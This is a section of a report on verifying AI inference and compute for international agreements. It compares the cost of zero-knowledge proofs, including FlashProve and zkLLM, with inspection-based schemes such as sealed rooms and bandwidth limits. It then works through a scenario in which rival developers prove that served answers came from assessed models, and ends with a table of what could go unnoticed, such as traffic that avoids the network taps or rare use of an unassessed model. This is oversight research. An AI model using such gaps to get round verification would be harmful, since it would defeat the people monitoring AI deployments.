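Most papers on checking AI computation dismiss zero-knowledge proofs as requiring too much computation, but most of those judgements were made before FlashProve appeared in November 2026. Pal and colleagues describe proofs of inference as thousands of times slower than running the model, and Anchuri and colleagues put the overhead of short cryptographic proofs at typically 1,000 times or more. FlashProve's overhead is 72 to 94 times, which makes both figures out of date, at least for the models it supports.

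zkLLM would take about 13 minutes to prove an answer of 2,000 tokens, much less than the widely repeated estimate of about 18 days. *DiFR (2025)*, which presents a statistical method for checking answers, repeats that estimate from an earlier calculation, which multiplies zkLLM's time for one pass, 803 seconds, by 2,000. But one pass already covers 2,048 tokens, and a prover that has the finished answer can prove all its tokens together.

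In *Beyond Training* (September 2026), Ansari reached a similar conclusion about proofs of inference. Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI models in use and classed these proofs as "requires R&D", meaning roughly five to ten years away, and trusted execution environments as "near-term", or two to three years away. The ratings rest partly on documents from four large providers, none of which offered zero-knowledge proofs. A second person checked seven of the 20 ratings.

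FlashProve weakens Ansari's argument that proofs for leading models take far too much computation to be commercially viable. On the same scale, "near-term" means the technology exists but still needs integration or scaling up, which now seems to describe proofs for short answers from some models, but not for long conversations with random word choice.

Ansari also found that none of the 20 methods was adequate against a highly capable state running the model. Faster proofs would not change that if the state could use another computer.

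The dispute over training arises partly because the two groups consider different tasks. Baker and colleagues' 2025 estimate of 500,000-fold is for proving a whole training run, whereas Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would prove only a random sample. Both could be right. Sampling takes less computation, but its riskiest problem is proving the backward calculation in floating-point arithmetic, which FlashProve does not solve.

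### What states could verify without these proofs

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology. The report makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can easily spread training over many sites and that militaries will use AI for secret work. It finds that states could not reliably verify rules for computing in data centres today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort.

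One such scheme would need special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, where computers could check secret data. Harack and colleagues are much less optimistic about detailed rules for AI-controlled weapons, because the weapons move around and militaries would not want to expose them.

Scher and Thiergart think that physical access can often replace technology that is not ready. For example, inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of 128 chips but only a slow connection to the outside, which would be enough for text but not for the updates that chips exchange during training. At 10 megabytes per second, an update the size of Llama 3.1's weights would take 22.5 hours to send. Inspectors would not need to see any code. However, training methods that exchange data less often could make the limit less effective.

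The case for zero-knowledge proofs is strongest when the parties will not let anyone else's computers handle their secrets, even in a sealed room. Parties that accept inspectors and sealed rooms can begin verifying claims sooner and with less new technology. When FlashProve came out, UA.News reported that no laboratory planned to use it in a service.

### Two developers agree to serve only assessed models

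Suppose two rival developers, each with 10,000 chips, agree to serve customers only with models that an independent evaluator has assessed. The evaluator requires each developer to prove that its test answers came from weights it had committed to, and adds that commitment to a public register.

The developers also commit to lists of their chips. Network taps record hashes of each developer's traffic, and at the end of each day the developer publishes the Merkle root of a log of all its requests and answers. The rival sends a random number only after the root is published, and this number selects 3,000 requests from the log. For each one, the developer proves that the entry matches the recorded traffic and that a model on the register produced the answer.

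If 0.1% of requests went to an unassessed model, one day's 3,000 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one such request. If the share were 0.001%, the chance would be only 3%, rising to about 59% over 30 days. At FlashProve's speed, 3,000 proofs for 1,024-token requests would take 7.8 hours on one graphics card, a tiny part of the developer's fleet.

FlashProve could not yet meet all the needs of such an agreement. Its verifier needs to see the prompt and the answer, which would show the rival what customers had written. A neutral organisation could check the proofs instead, or the developers could extend the system to keep the prompt and answer hidden. The developers would also have to serve the integer version of their models or use a method that tolerates rounding errors. Until they solved these problems, they could repeat the selected requests in a sealed room.

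Even a good system would raise some false alarms. Suppose 0.1% of honest answers fail because of hardware faults or bugs. Then 3,000 checks a day would produce an average of three failures a day, and a rule that treated every failure as cheating would accuse an honest developer almost daily. Cankaya warns that such a rule would soon destroy an agreement, while excusing every failure would let cheats easily blame theirs on faults or bugs.

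The developers could instead investigate after ten failures in a day. An honest developer would reach that number about once in 900 days. A developer that sent 0.5% of requests to an unassessed model would reach it on about 98% of days, but one that sent only 0.1% would reach it on about 8%. Allowing for accidental failures therefore also allows a little cheating, unless investigators can find out why a check failed.

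| Question | Evidence | What could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Did an assessed model answer the logged requests? | Proofs for 3,000 random requests a day | Rare use of another model |
| Does the log include every request? | Network taps, and test purchases by the rival | Traffic that avoids the taps |
| Do the listed chips do other work? | Committed chip-hours, power readings and repeated calculations | Work equal to about 6% of capacity, even in Kimpson and colleagues' best case |
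| Are there other chips? | Sales records, inspections and whistleblowers | A well-hidden site |
| Are the assessed models safe? | The evaluator's tests | Dangers that the tests miss |

The agreement's wording leaves further gaps. A promise about models that serve customers does not stop a developer from using an unassessed model for its own research. An assessed model can also do forbidden work for a customer, and a proof that the right model answered would still be valid. To catch such work, someone would have to define it and let a program read the messages, either in a sealed room or inside a much larger proof.
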